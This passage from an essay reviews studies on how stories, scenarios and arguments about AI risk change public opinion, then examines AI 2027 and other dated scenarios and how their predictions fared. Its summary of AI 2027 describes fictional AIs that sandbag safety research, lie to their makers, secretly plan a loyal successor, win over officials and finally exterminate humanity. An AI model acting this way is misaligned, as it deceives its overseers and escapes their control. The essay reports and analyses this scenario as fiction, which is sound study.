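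Carpenter had also tested whether the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" frightens the public. In her survey, support for a ban was as high when she used that name as when she described a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that people fear the weapons rather than the label, although the label did seem to affect press coverage. Other wording can matter, according to a political scientist who had done a similar survey. He reports in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary.

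Carpenter then ran a larger test with her colleague Kevin Young, which they describe on Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half were asked this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards. If being reminded of such films affects opinion, the first half should have been more hostile to the weapons. On average they were not, and calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference either.

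Only the most enthusiastic science fiction viewers reacted to the reminder. They already opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and opposed them even more if they had just answered the questions about films. The first difference is a correlation, since viewers chose what to watch. The second is better evidence because Young and Carpenter varied the order of the questions, but it comes from a small part of the sample and might not appear in another survey.

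Young and Carpenter conclude that films about evil machines have no measurable effect on most people, but their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they only reminded people of such films and did not show them any. Nearly every American adult knows roughly what the Terminator is, so both halves of the sample already had that knowledge. If the films had made the whole country warier of armed robots in the 1980s and 1990s, this experiment would not have detected it. When asked to explain their fears, few people mentioned science fiction and most gave moral or tactical reasons, but those answers have the same weakness as the campaigners' interviews.

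The result still counts against the claim that campaigners created public fear by borrowing from Hollywood. Engineers or officials who think the term "killer robots" manipulates the public should expect much the same opposition under a less dramatic name.

### One victim or many

An honours thesis by Tabi Ward, which Ward and colleagues describe in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, comes closest to testing stories about AI against plain information. They recruited 1,794 people online in the United States, Britain and Australia, and gave each of them a short text about one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each text had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the size of the problem. The team drafted both versions with ChatGPT and edited them to match in length and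 tone.

Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading. Concern rose in both groups, but people who read the statistics ended up 0.06 points less concerned than those who read about one victim. A gap this large would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.016), but it is tiny on any scale researchers normally use for such questions. The rise in both groups is harder to interpret because no group read something unrelated. Participants answered the same question before and after reading about a danger, so they could have guessed that the researchers expected their concern to rise.

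Ward and colleagues attribute 0.04 of the 0.06 points to vividness. Readers rated the stories about one victim as more vivid, and those who gave higher ratings were more concerned. A second explanation, that a single case makes a risk seem easier to control, accounted for almost none of the 0.06 points. But vividness was not randomly assigned, so readers may have rated the stories as more vivid because they were already concerned.

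The most compelling text was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It was also the only one about an imagined future, while the others came from news reports. An invented case can therefore be as compelling as real ones, at least when the invented one involves a nerve agent and the real ones involve a camera that misidentifies people. An experiment could test whether being fictional helps or hurts by giving two groups the same nerve agent story and telling only one of them that it had happened.

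The small advantage of a single victim is also a problem for anyone who wants people to worry in proportion to the danger. Readers in this experiment became slightly more concerned after reading one person's story than after reading statistics, even though only the statistics showed how many people the technology harms. Ward and colleagues say they are not judging whether more concern is good, and they mention that the television series *Chernobyl* may have frightened people too much about nuclear power.

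They point out that warnings about human extinction are especially difficult here because the victims would be everyone, and no one has been harmed yet. They advise against examples like asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, and suggest describing AI systems that earn money and rent computers until there are billions of them. The second example is easier to picture, but it has no victim either, and they didn't test either example.

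### Extinction and nearer harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and advocacy organisations, compared warnings about extinction with warnings about jobs, children and other themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wrote 18 one-line messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set, so each message came up about three times per person. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by those about children, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

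This method ranks messages well but does not measure whether any of them changes people's minds. A message does well only if people prefer it to the others, so one of the six themes must come last even if all of them would lead people to sign petitions. People may also like a message without acting on it. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

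One fourteen-word message used what Trippenbach and colleagues call a storytelling approach. Its speaker had found AI a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". The message did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. This is a reason not to put a story into a single sentence, but it is little evidence about longer stories, because nobody can become absorbed in a message that short or get to know its speaker.

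Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure of extinction messages: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They think underestimating exponential growth makes a scenario such as *AI 2027* seem unrealistic to ordinary readers. All three explanations are plausible, but the message test cannot separate them, and none of its participants read a scenario. A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely. Noah Wilson, who has tried to convince friends and family that AI could cause a catastrophe, finds that they tend to hear it as far-fetched science fiction and remind him of earlier panics that came to nothing.

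*The Day After* is an obvious problem for the first explanation, since a huge audience chose to watch a film about a war that could kill them. Trippenbach and colleagues say the film succeeded in mobilising the public. They suggest that nuclear war was easier to relate to because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. But support for a nuclear freeze did not rise, so the film is better evidence for their claim that a story can get people thinking about a danger than for their claim that it mobilised the public.

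Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. News of real deaths seems to have caught the attention of people the open letters had not reached, although search counts don't show what those people concluded.

Some critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased software, false information and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.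 ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines, which came from real articles, in the style of the *New York Times*.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably make people less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, worry about what AI could do in the present rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people's ratings of how much present harms would matter if they occurred fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. In the third, those ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

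Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look like real effects even if the headlines did nothing, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the drop of 0.42 points fell just short of the threshold. This drop was the only result that could support the distraction argument, and it did not reappear.

In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than extinction. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or", which is a fair reading of what individuals told him. But the critics were partly worried about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every risk as serious, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time. A ten-minute survey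 can't settle that part of the dispute.

The word "narrative" in the title may also mislead readers looking for evidence about fiction. Hoes and Gilardi use it to mean a way of presenting the facts, such as "AI is a threat to humanity", and their headlines had no characters or plot.

Longer texts can have larger effects, but again only on some beliefs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. Their views on who is responsible when AI causes harm did not change. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive, even though the articles were about dangers of that kind. The study had no comparison group that read nothing, but the change in views about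 AI's effect on society was so strong that it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The other 718 people in the experiment read one of two versions of neutral articles about AI. One used humanlike wording, such as a sentence about how language models "think", and the other referred to the "mechanisms behind them". The wording made hardly any difference, which fits O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that choices of style matter little on average. Fables make machines much more humanlike, though, and may affect readers in ways that a changed verb does not.

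Adding a date also seems to matter little. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told some that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates barely changed people's support for retraining, a basic income and other policies, or their estimates of when jobs would disappear. Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang think it may have sounded more believable.

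On this evidence, a near date alone does not make readers act, though writers of dated scenarios often hope it will. But a scenario also describes the steps leading up to the date, and those steps might make it believable. A reader who is told only "2026" has to invent the steps herself or reject the date.

### Plain arguments

The natural way to judge how well a parable persuades people about AI is to compare it with an argument. Arguments about AI persuade the public rather weakly. In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled around 570 Americans for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven short texts, ten of them real arguments, and then gave a new estimate.

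In the first small round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Those who lowered them often still called the argument fairly compelling. The pollsters eventually blamed the counterarguments they had listed under each argument, and when they removed these, estimates rose overall. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%. If each person who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would have occurred roughly 7% of the time, so this small rise could be luck.

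One of the eleven texts was a decoy. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, though it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut his estimate from 26% to 0%. The pollsters call the survey "small and scrappy", and these answers suggest that some people responded without much thought.

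The argument least effective at raising people's estimates of the risk was that experts take it seriously. A commenter plausibly attributed this to the text's example of an expert estimate, which was 5%. People had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so many of them would have learned that experts were less worried than they were.

The arguments that did best were about people, such as humans misusing powerful tools or events moving too fast for anyone to handle. Arguments about a new kind of being that might compete with us, as in Bostrom's owl story and Yudkowsky's dragon story, did less well. The pollsters tested no fables, so a vivid story about an owl might have done better, but the results suggest that a writer who wants to reach the general public could include a careless person in the story.

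Counterarguments complicate any comparison between essays and fiction. Bostrom's fable of the sparrows presents no list of objections. In an experiment, it would probably persuade more people than a balanced essay that gives a counterargument to each point. This could be because the fable leaves out the other side, which an essay can do just as easily. A fair comparison needs a one-sided essay or a fable with objections attached.

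### An evening at Harvard

The largest shift in any of these studies came from a public event. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed.

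About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. In each survey, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unhindered. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The middle ranges were 20 points wide, so most of the rise amounts to about a third of the respondents moving up one range.

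People who had known little about the subject moved most.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The pattern resembles the results on science funding, where writing a personal story had the largest advantage among people who knew little. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to follow objections such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values. That might be right, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers. The organisers also asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just heard a lot that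 was new to them may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand, which would strengthen the pattern.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and started out far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. People may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. There was no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed after an hour-long talk on another subject. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they left because they were unconvinced, the reported rise is too large. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the study.

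The book tells many parables, but the survey covers only people who heard Soares speak, not the book's readers. They heard him summarize the case and present and answer a set of objections in person, and he plainly believed what he was saying. Any of these could have made them more worried. The survey is decent evidence that newcomers who come to hear the argument for an hour often leave more worried, but it doesn't show whether a parable would have worked better than a diagram.

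### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have given some people a parable or a dated scenario about AI and others the same content as a plain argument. The nearest attempt is Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts who were each randomly assigned one of four texts: Russell's essay *Of myths and moonshine*, an older warning by Bill Joy that deals largely with other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

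Field's design is the only one here that compares a scenario with an argument, but it can't isolate the effect of telling a story, because Russell and Aschenbrenner make different claims and Russell wrote a textbook that many of these experts will have studied. The groups, with about 28 people reading each text, were also too small. A simple comparison between two of them would usually miss any difference of less than about 0.75 SD, which is several times larger than the usual gap between stories and other messages. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make somewhat smaller differences detectable.

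A better experiment would not be hard to design. To test the fable of the sparrows, one group would read the fable. A second would read a plain version of the same argument, about as long but without the birds: people want to build a machine that could overpower them, they do not know how to control it, and they may not get a second try, so they should learn to control it first. A third would read the plain version and then the fable, the order Aristotle recommended. A fourth would read about something else. For a dated scenario, the plain version would list its forecasts and the reasons for each.

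The smaller the difference an experiment aims to detect, the more people it needs. For an 80% chance of finding a difference of d SDs between two groups at the usual significance threshold, each group needs about 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)² people. Health researchers found that stories beat other messages by about 0.13 SD. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 930 people in each group, or 3,700 across all four. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for a single experiment, so a study of this size is feasible. It would be worth repeating with several fables and scenarios, because the effect of one story is a poor predictor of the effect of another.

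The questions should cover more than how worried readers are. Readers could also estimate how likely a machine is to escape control, say which policies they support, and write down the best objection they can think of. Asking again a month later would show whether each group still remembered the reasoning or only a detail of the story, such as the owl.

Another group of readers would help show whether the fable persuades people for a good reason. This group would read a version in which the one-eyed sparrow gives the same warning, but the sparrows find a tiny species of owl that can never grow stronger than they are. That removes the premise the argument depends on. If these readers became as worried about AI as the others, the reasoning in the original fable would explain little of its success.

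## Dated AI scenarios and the people who acted on them, 2025 and 2026

A dated scenario gives the month or year of each main event, so anyone can later check whether it happened. Bostrom's fable of the sparrows has no date and no ending, so a reader who dislikes it can only dispute the comparison between AI and an owl.

A date also gives readers something to prepare for. An official can ask what her department should have ready by then, and an investor can sell beforehand. In 2025 and 2026 the American vice president, members of the European Parliament and many traders read such scenarios, though what any of them did as a result is harder to establish.

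### What happens in AI 2027

The best-known of these scenarios is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, led the work. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

*AI 2027* begins in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often bungle the job. By early 2026, a fictional company called OpenBrain is using its own AI to make its research on algorithms 50% faster. That summer, China's leader starts to merge the country's AI research into one collective, with a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant. Late in the year, ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington.

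In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the model Agent-2 in February 2027 by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of an AI that writes code better than any human. In September its successor, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed. AI systems now do most of the work of improving AI systems, a loop that forecasters call an intelligence explosion.

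Agent-4 does not share its makers' goals. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. It plans to build a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The safety staff become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of it and the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose. The company's leaders hesitate to stop because DeepCent is only two months behind. Someone leaks the staff's memo to the *New York Times*, and in October a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

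*AI 2027* then splits into alternative endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. The next model, Agent-5, wins over officials and generals by being the best adviser they have ever had. In 2028 it directs the building of factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that is secretly a bargain between themselves. In mid-2030 the AI they designed together releases a dozen biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors.

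In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to reassess. Engineers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a model whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and the president partly makes up for the difference by giving OpenBrain its American rivals' computers. This time the American AIs end up doing what people want, but a group of perhaps twenty executives and officials controls them, and some members have fantasised about taking over the world.

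### How the authors wrote it

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Filan (2026) in the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that many people had said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. He said the scenario was meant to give critics something definite to disagree with, and to reach more people, because a concrete story feels more pressing than an abstract argument. In an introduction that Manuel reposted, Kokotajlo hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" closely enough to help people prepare.

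Before AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario running up to 2026. In it he predicted American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step in words. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and started again. It drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs and decide what each would do next. These exercises partly make up for a weakness of fiction, that one author decides how everybody behaves. Someone playing the Chinese leader may refuse to make the mistake that the plot needs. But if all the players think an intelligence explosion is likely, the exercise can't test whether they are right.

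The authors did not expect events to go exactly like this. A story with so many details is bound to be improbable as a whole, because each added detail makes it less likely, and Lifland said they had aimed for as much detail as they could include while staying plausible. They gave the particular goals of their AI a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%. Many of them put the chance that a hostile AI in control would kill everyone, as it does in the story, close to 50%. Lifland puts it lower, since keeping people alive would require very little from such an AI.

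Choosing the likeliest event at every step would also have failed. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will leave it out every time, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. He thinks the scenario probably included too few strange events, though each one would have given critics an easy target.

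When the story appeared, the 2027 in its title was the authors' modal, or single likeliest, year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental work. Their medians, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, fell later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect AGI to come later. Lifland said that the title led readers to focus on the date more than the team had expected, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining the title.

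### One trend and its extrapolation

Alongside the story, the authors published research on computing power, security, the goals AIs might have, and the dates and speed of progress. The dates depend heavily on a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before an AI usually fails at it. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. The authors thought the doublings might keep getting faster.

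That assumption greatly affects the forecast date, so a reader can accept the measurements and still reject the date if they doubt the acceleration. Suppose an AI can manage one-hour tasks today, and the next doubling takes four months. Reaching tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires 11 doublings, or 44 months at a steady rate. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 27 months. At 40 months the formula gives an infinite time horizon, because the doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on) never add up to more than 40.

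The blogger titotal, the physicist who had disputed Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, criticized this model in detail. Lifland told Filan that he accepted some of the points and had changed the model, but thought titotal was too dismissive of such exercises in general. In August 2026, Lifland and his colleagues wrote in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a method. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and to extrapolate that.

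### Two complaints about technique

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, charged that *AI 2027* persuades mainly through narrative technique. The team has always been open about using it. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and the website credits him with the fun parts and the rest of the team with the boring ones. Lifland thinks the rewriting contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

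Readers can examine the research published with the story without caring about Agent-4, which is the obvious answer to Marcus. But Lifland's account of the order of the work partly supports Marcus. The team forecast computing power early and built the story on those forecasts. They finished the forecasts of dates and speed later, though readers who see a graph beside a story will probably assume that the graph came first. By then, moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes. Lifland said these later forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The story's timeline had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and they kept it although his median had moved later by the time they published.

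The journalist Mike Pearl complained that people write such stories backwards from the ending. According to its website, AI 2027 was written period by period, without aiming at any particular ending. That account fits the race version. But the slowdown version was written afterwards, from the same starting point, by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, which is close to what Pearl describes.

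Working backwards, the team tried for some time to write a good ending in which solving safety took more than a few months, but they could not come up with realistic enough politics that would allow the delay. In the version they published, a few months happen to be enough. Lifland said the whole team would agree that the people in that ending could not have been very confident of surviving. He also said they wrote two endings partly because, with only one, readers might have thought the team was more certain of disaster than it was.

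### What the vice president took from it

According to Rodriguez, more than a million people read *AI 2027* in its first few weeks. Lifland said it got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of outcomes. His impression is that many people have since started working on AI safety because of it, and that they understand the danger more clearly than other newcomers do.

The most powerful known reader is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*), and days later he interviewed Vance. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, reprints the exchange with Vance. Vance was worrying about a world with no cybersecurity, in which nobody's bank account is safe, when he said, "I actually read the paper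 of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

Readers disagreed about whether *AI 2027* had succeeded in Washington. One critic argued that the story had failed completely if its purpose was to get the White House to consider a pause. In his view, the arms race with China drives the plot, and Alexander's rewriting had made it so exciting that the warning about losing control got lost. He added that politicians offered a choice between pausing and beating China will choose beating China every time. Another reader replied that Washington had thought about new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade before *AI 2027*, so it was an achievement for a vice president to discuss a pause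 without dismissing it.

The interview can't settle this, because nobody asked Vance about a pause before he read the story, and Douthat had already brought up the arms race in his question. The plot better shows what a careful reader could have learned. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders use the same reasoning as Vance, and everyone dies as a result. Vance worried that China would not stop, but in this ending China's leader, frightened by his own experts, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and the Americans refuse because they are winning. Either Vance did not find that part believable or it made less of an impression on him than the theft of Agent-2.

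James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster technological progress, drew a different lesson from the story. He opposed any pre-emptive pause and wanted American companies to keep going. But he also wanted governments to rehearse such scenarios the way they had rehearsed nuclear confrontations, and America and China to start discussing immediately what each would do. He had also asked ChatGPT and Claude where the newest Claude model belonged on the story's timeline. ChatGPT placed it in September or October 2025, and Claude placed itself a little later.

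### How the dated claims have fared

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares each measurable claim in the group's own scenario with what happened, and finds that progress overall ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the claims without numbers were on schedule, although some were easy to get right, such as the description of how companies train chatbots, which was already true when the story came out.

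The August update raised the figure to between 70 and 90%. The table gives some of the individual results from both.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on a standard coding test reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| Its valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
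| It leads other American companies by 3 to 9 months | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | "Very on-point", by the authors' own verdict |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index, which may understate the gap |
| OpenBrain can keep out top criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet do so |

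The scenario was more or less right about the technology and the money, though its dates were somewhat early, and it was less accurate about politics. The forecasters called public concern about AI their biggest error. The survey question they had chosen showed no increase, but they felt that AI mattered much more to people than it had a year before, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong question.

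In the story, the period in which AI goes from automating code to superintelligence runs from January 2027, 21 months after publication, to December 2027. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32, so the period begins in December 2027 and ends around the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then pushed both dates back further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected spending on computers to grow more slowly.

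The grades depend on choices that the authors made after the fact. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February, not 65%. On coding time horizons, actual progress was 104% as fast as in one version of their 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as in the graph they had published, which turned out to contain a mistake. The August figure leaves out some expired claims, including the coding test they had missed by more than ten points, but also claims about computing power that had mostly gone well. They published the individual results in a spreadsheet, so others can redo the calculation.

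*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, gives each of the scenario's claims its own page, with the evidence on both sides and one of six labels, from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable". Commenting on an assessment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the original graders explained that a very low score for research speed came mostly from a revised estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. He added that revenue was ahead of the scenario's forecast. A reader of the February grading thought it had been too kind on one point. Different companies led in different areas by then, so he thought the authors should have said which one they counted as the leader. He also doubted that any company was keeping a much better model to itself for months, as OpenBrain does in the story.

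The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. In July 2025 they pushed back their model's date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. By the time Lifland spoke to Filan, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland's own was 2035. Progress in coding then surprised them, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. The August update brought the dates forward slightly again. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecasting by then, gave a 60% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030.

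Since August their forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing it down. That is a sensible thing to estimate, but it makes the forecasts harder to check, because if Congress slows the companies and the predicted events haven't happened by the end of 2030, nobody will be able to tell whether the date was wrong.

Correct early predictions are a reason to believe a scenario's ending only if people who reject the scenario expected something else. Suppose a sceptic gives the whole scenario a 10% chance of being right. She thinks AI would take over much of coding by 2026 with 90% probability if the scenario is right and 30% if it is wrong. When it happens, her 10% should rise to 25% (0.09 ÷ 0.36), which is a large change but still leaves her thinking the scenario is probably wrong. Its authors wrote in 2025 that their claims were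 much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the claims that matter most, that an AI will scheme against its makers and that it will win, concern the later period.

### A memo from 2028

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment in the United States has passed 10% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. The AI does everything its makers promised. Companies replace office workers with it and spend the savings on more of it. When the dismissed workers stop spending, other companies suffer and cut jobs too. Borrowers with excellent credit begin to miss mortgage payments. Citrini called this a scenario, not a prediction.

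The next day, the S&P 500 fell by about 1% and the Dow Jones by about 1.7%. Shares in some companies that the memo had named as victims, such as DoorDash and American Express, fell much further. Many news reports blamed the memo.

The Citrini memo probably contributed to the fall in share prices. The fall among the companies it named is the best evidence, since a general worry about the economy would not have affected them in particular. But investors had already been selling software shares for weeks out of fear of AI, and President Trump had announced a higher tariff on imports over the weekend. IBM had its worst day in decades after Anthropic described how its AI could modernise the old programs that IBM's customers pay to maintain. The S&P 500 also loses 1% in a day many times in an ordinary year. A better test of the memo's effect would compare the companies it named with similar ones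 that it left out.

Even traders who thought the story was nonsense had a reason to sell if they expected others to panic, because they could make money by selling first. A fall in prices is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than questionnaire answers would be, and a story about a crash might help to cause one.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. It pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were increasing. It argued that new technology usually spreads slowly, and that if companies tried to automate everything at once, the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for many tasks. It also argued that cheaper production normally makes a society richer, because prices fall and people can buy more.

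The central question in the dispute is what happens to the money saved. Suppose a company replaces 100 employees, who together earned $10 million a year and spent $9 million of it, with an AI system that costs $2 million. The company's owners gain $8 million. If they spend or invest nearly all of it, demand stays about the same and the dismissed workers may find jobs elsewhere. If they spend only a quarter and leave the rest idle, total spending falls from $9 million to $4 million, even if the AI supplier spends all of its $2 million. The memo's scenario requires something like the second case across the whole economy, for years, without a government or central bank doing enough to counter it. Citadel's figures on job advertisements show that the spiral had not begun in early 2026, but they can't rule out that it will begin later, when AI can do more of the work.

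### Europe 2031

In June 2026 another group applied the dated AI scenario to Europe in *Europe 2031*. A journalist turned the group's draft into a story, much as Alexander had done for Kokotajlo's team. Members of the European Parliament read it, and critics disputed its premises.

Criticism of a scenario's premises is easier to use than complaints about its drama, because a member of parliament can ask a researcher to check a premise but can do little about exciting prose. Reading the story is only a first step, however. Historians can trace Reagan's question about *WarGames* through memos to a signed directive, but no such record exists yet for *Europe 2031*.

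### A plan in the form of a story

On 9 July 2026, Kokotajlo's team published another dated scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, this time to present what they called the least bad plan they knew of. In Rodriguez and Cox's outline of the plot, the United States and China make a deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each can verify it. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. In the meantime, the world works on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want, and on spreading the benefits and power of AI widely, while keeping open the possibility of turning back.

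Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, calls the plan "a wish list" rather than another prediction. Lifland had already agreed with Filan that in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the team had forecast what governments would do and wished for a lucky break in alignment, whereas in the new scenario they would wish for good government decisions and forecast the technical work.

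*AI 2040* is a wish list, so it lacks the main advantage of a dated forecast, which is that readers can check it. If there is no treaty by 2030, *AI 2040* will not have been wrong, because it never predicted one. It can be wrong only about what would happen if governments followed the plan, and nobody can check that unless they do. In the meantime, critics have to ask whether each step would work and whether anyone in power would take it. In an interview for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo explained why he had already changed his estimate of how likely politicians are to adopt the plan.

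In August his team followed the story with proposals for regulating AI companies within the United States, and the AI Futures Project reports that he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The invitation to testify doesn't show whether he was asked because of *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* or his years at OpenAI.

### Scenario scrutiny

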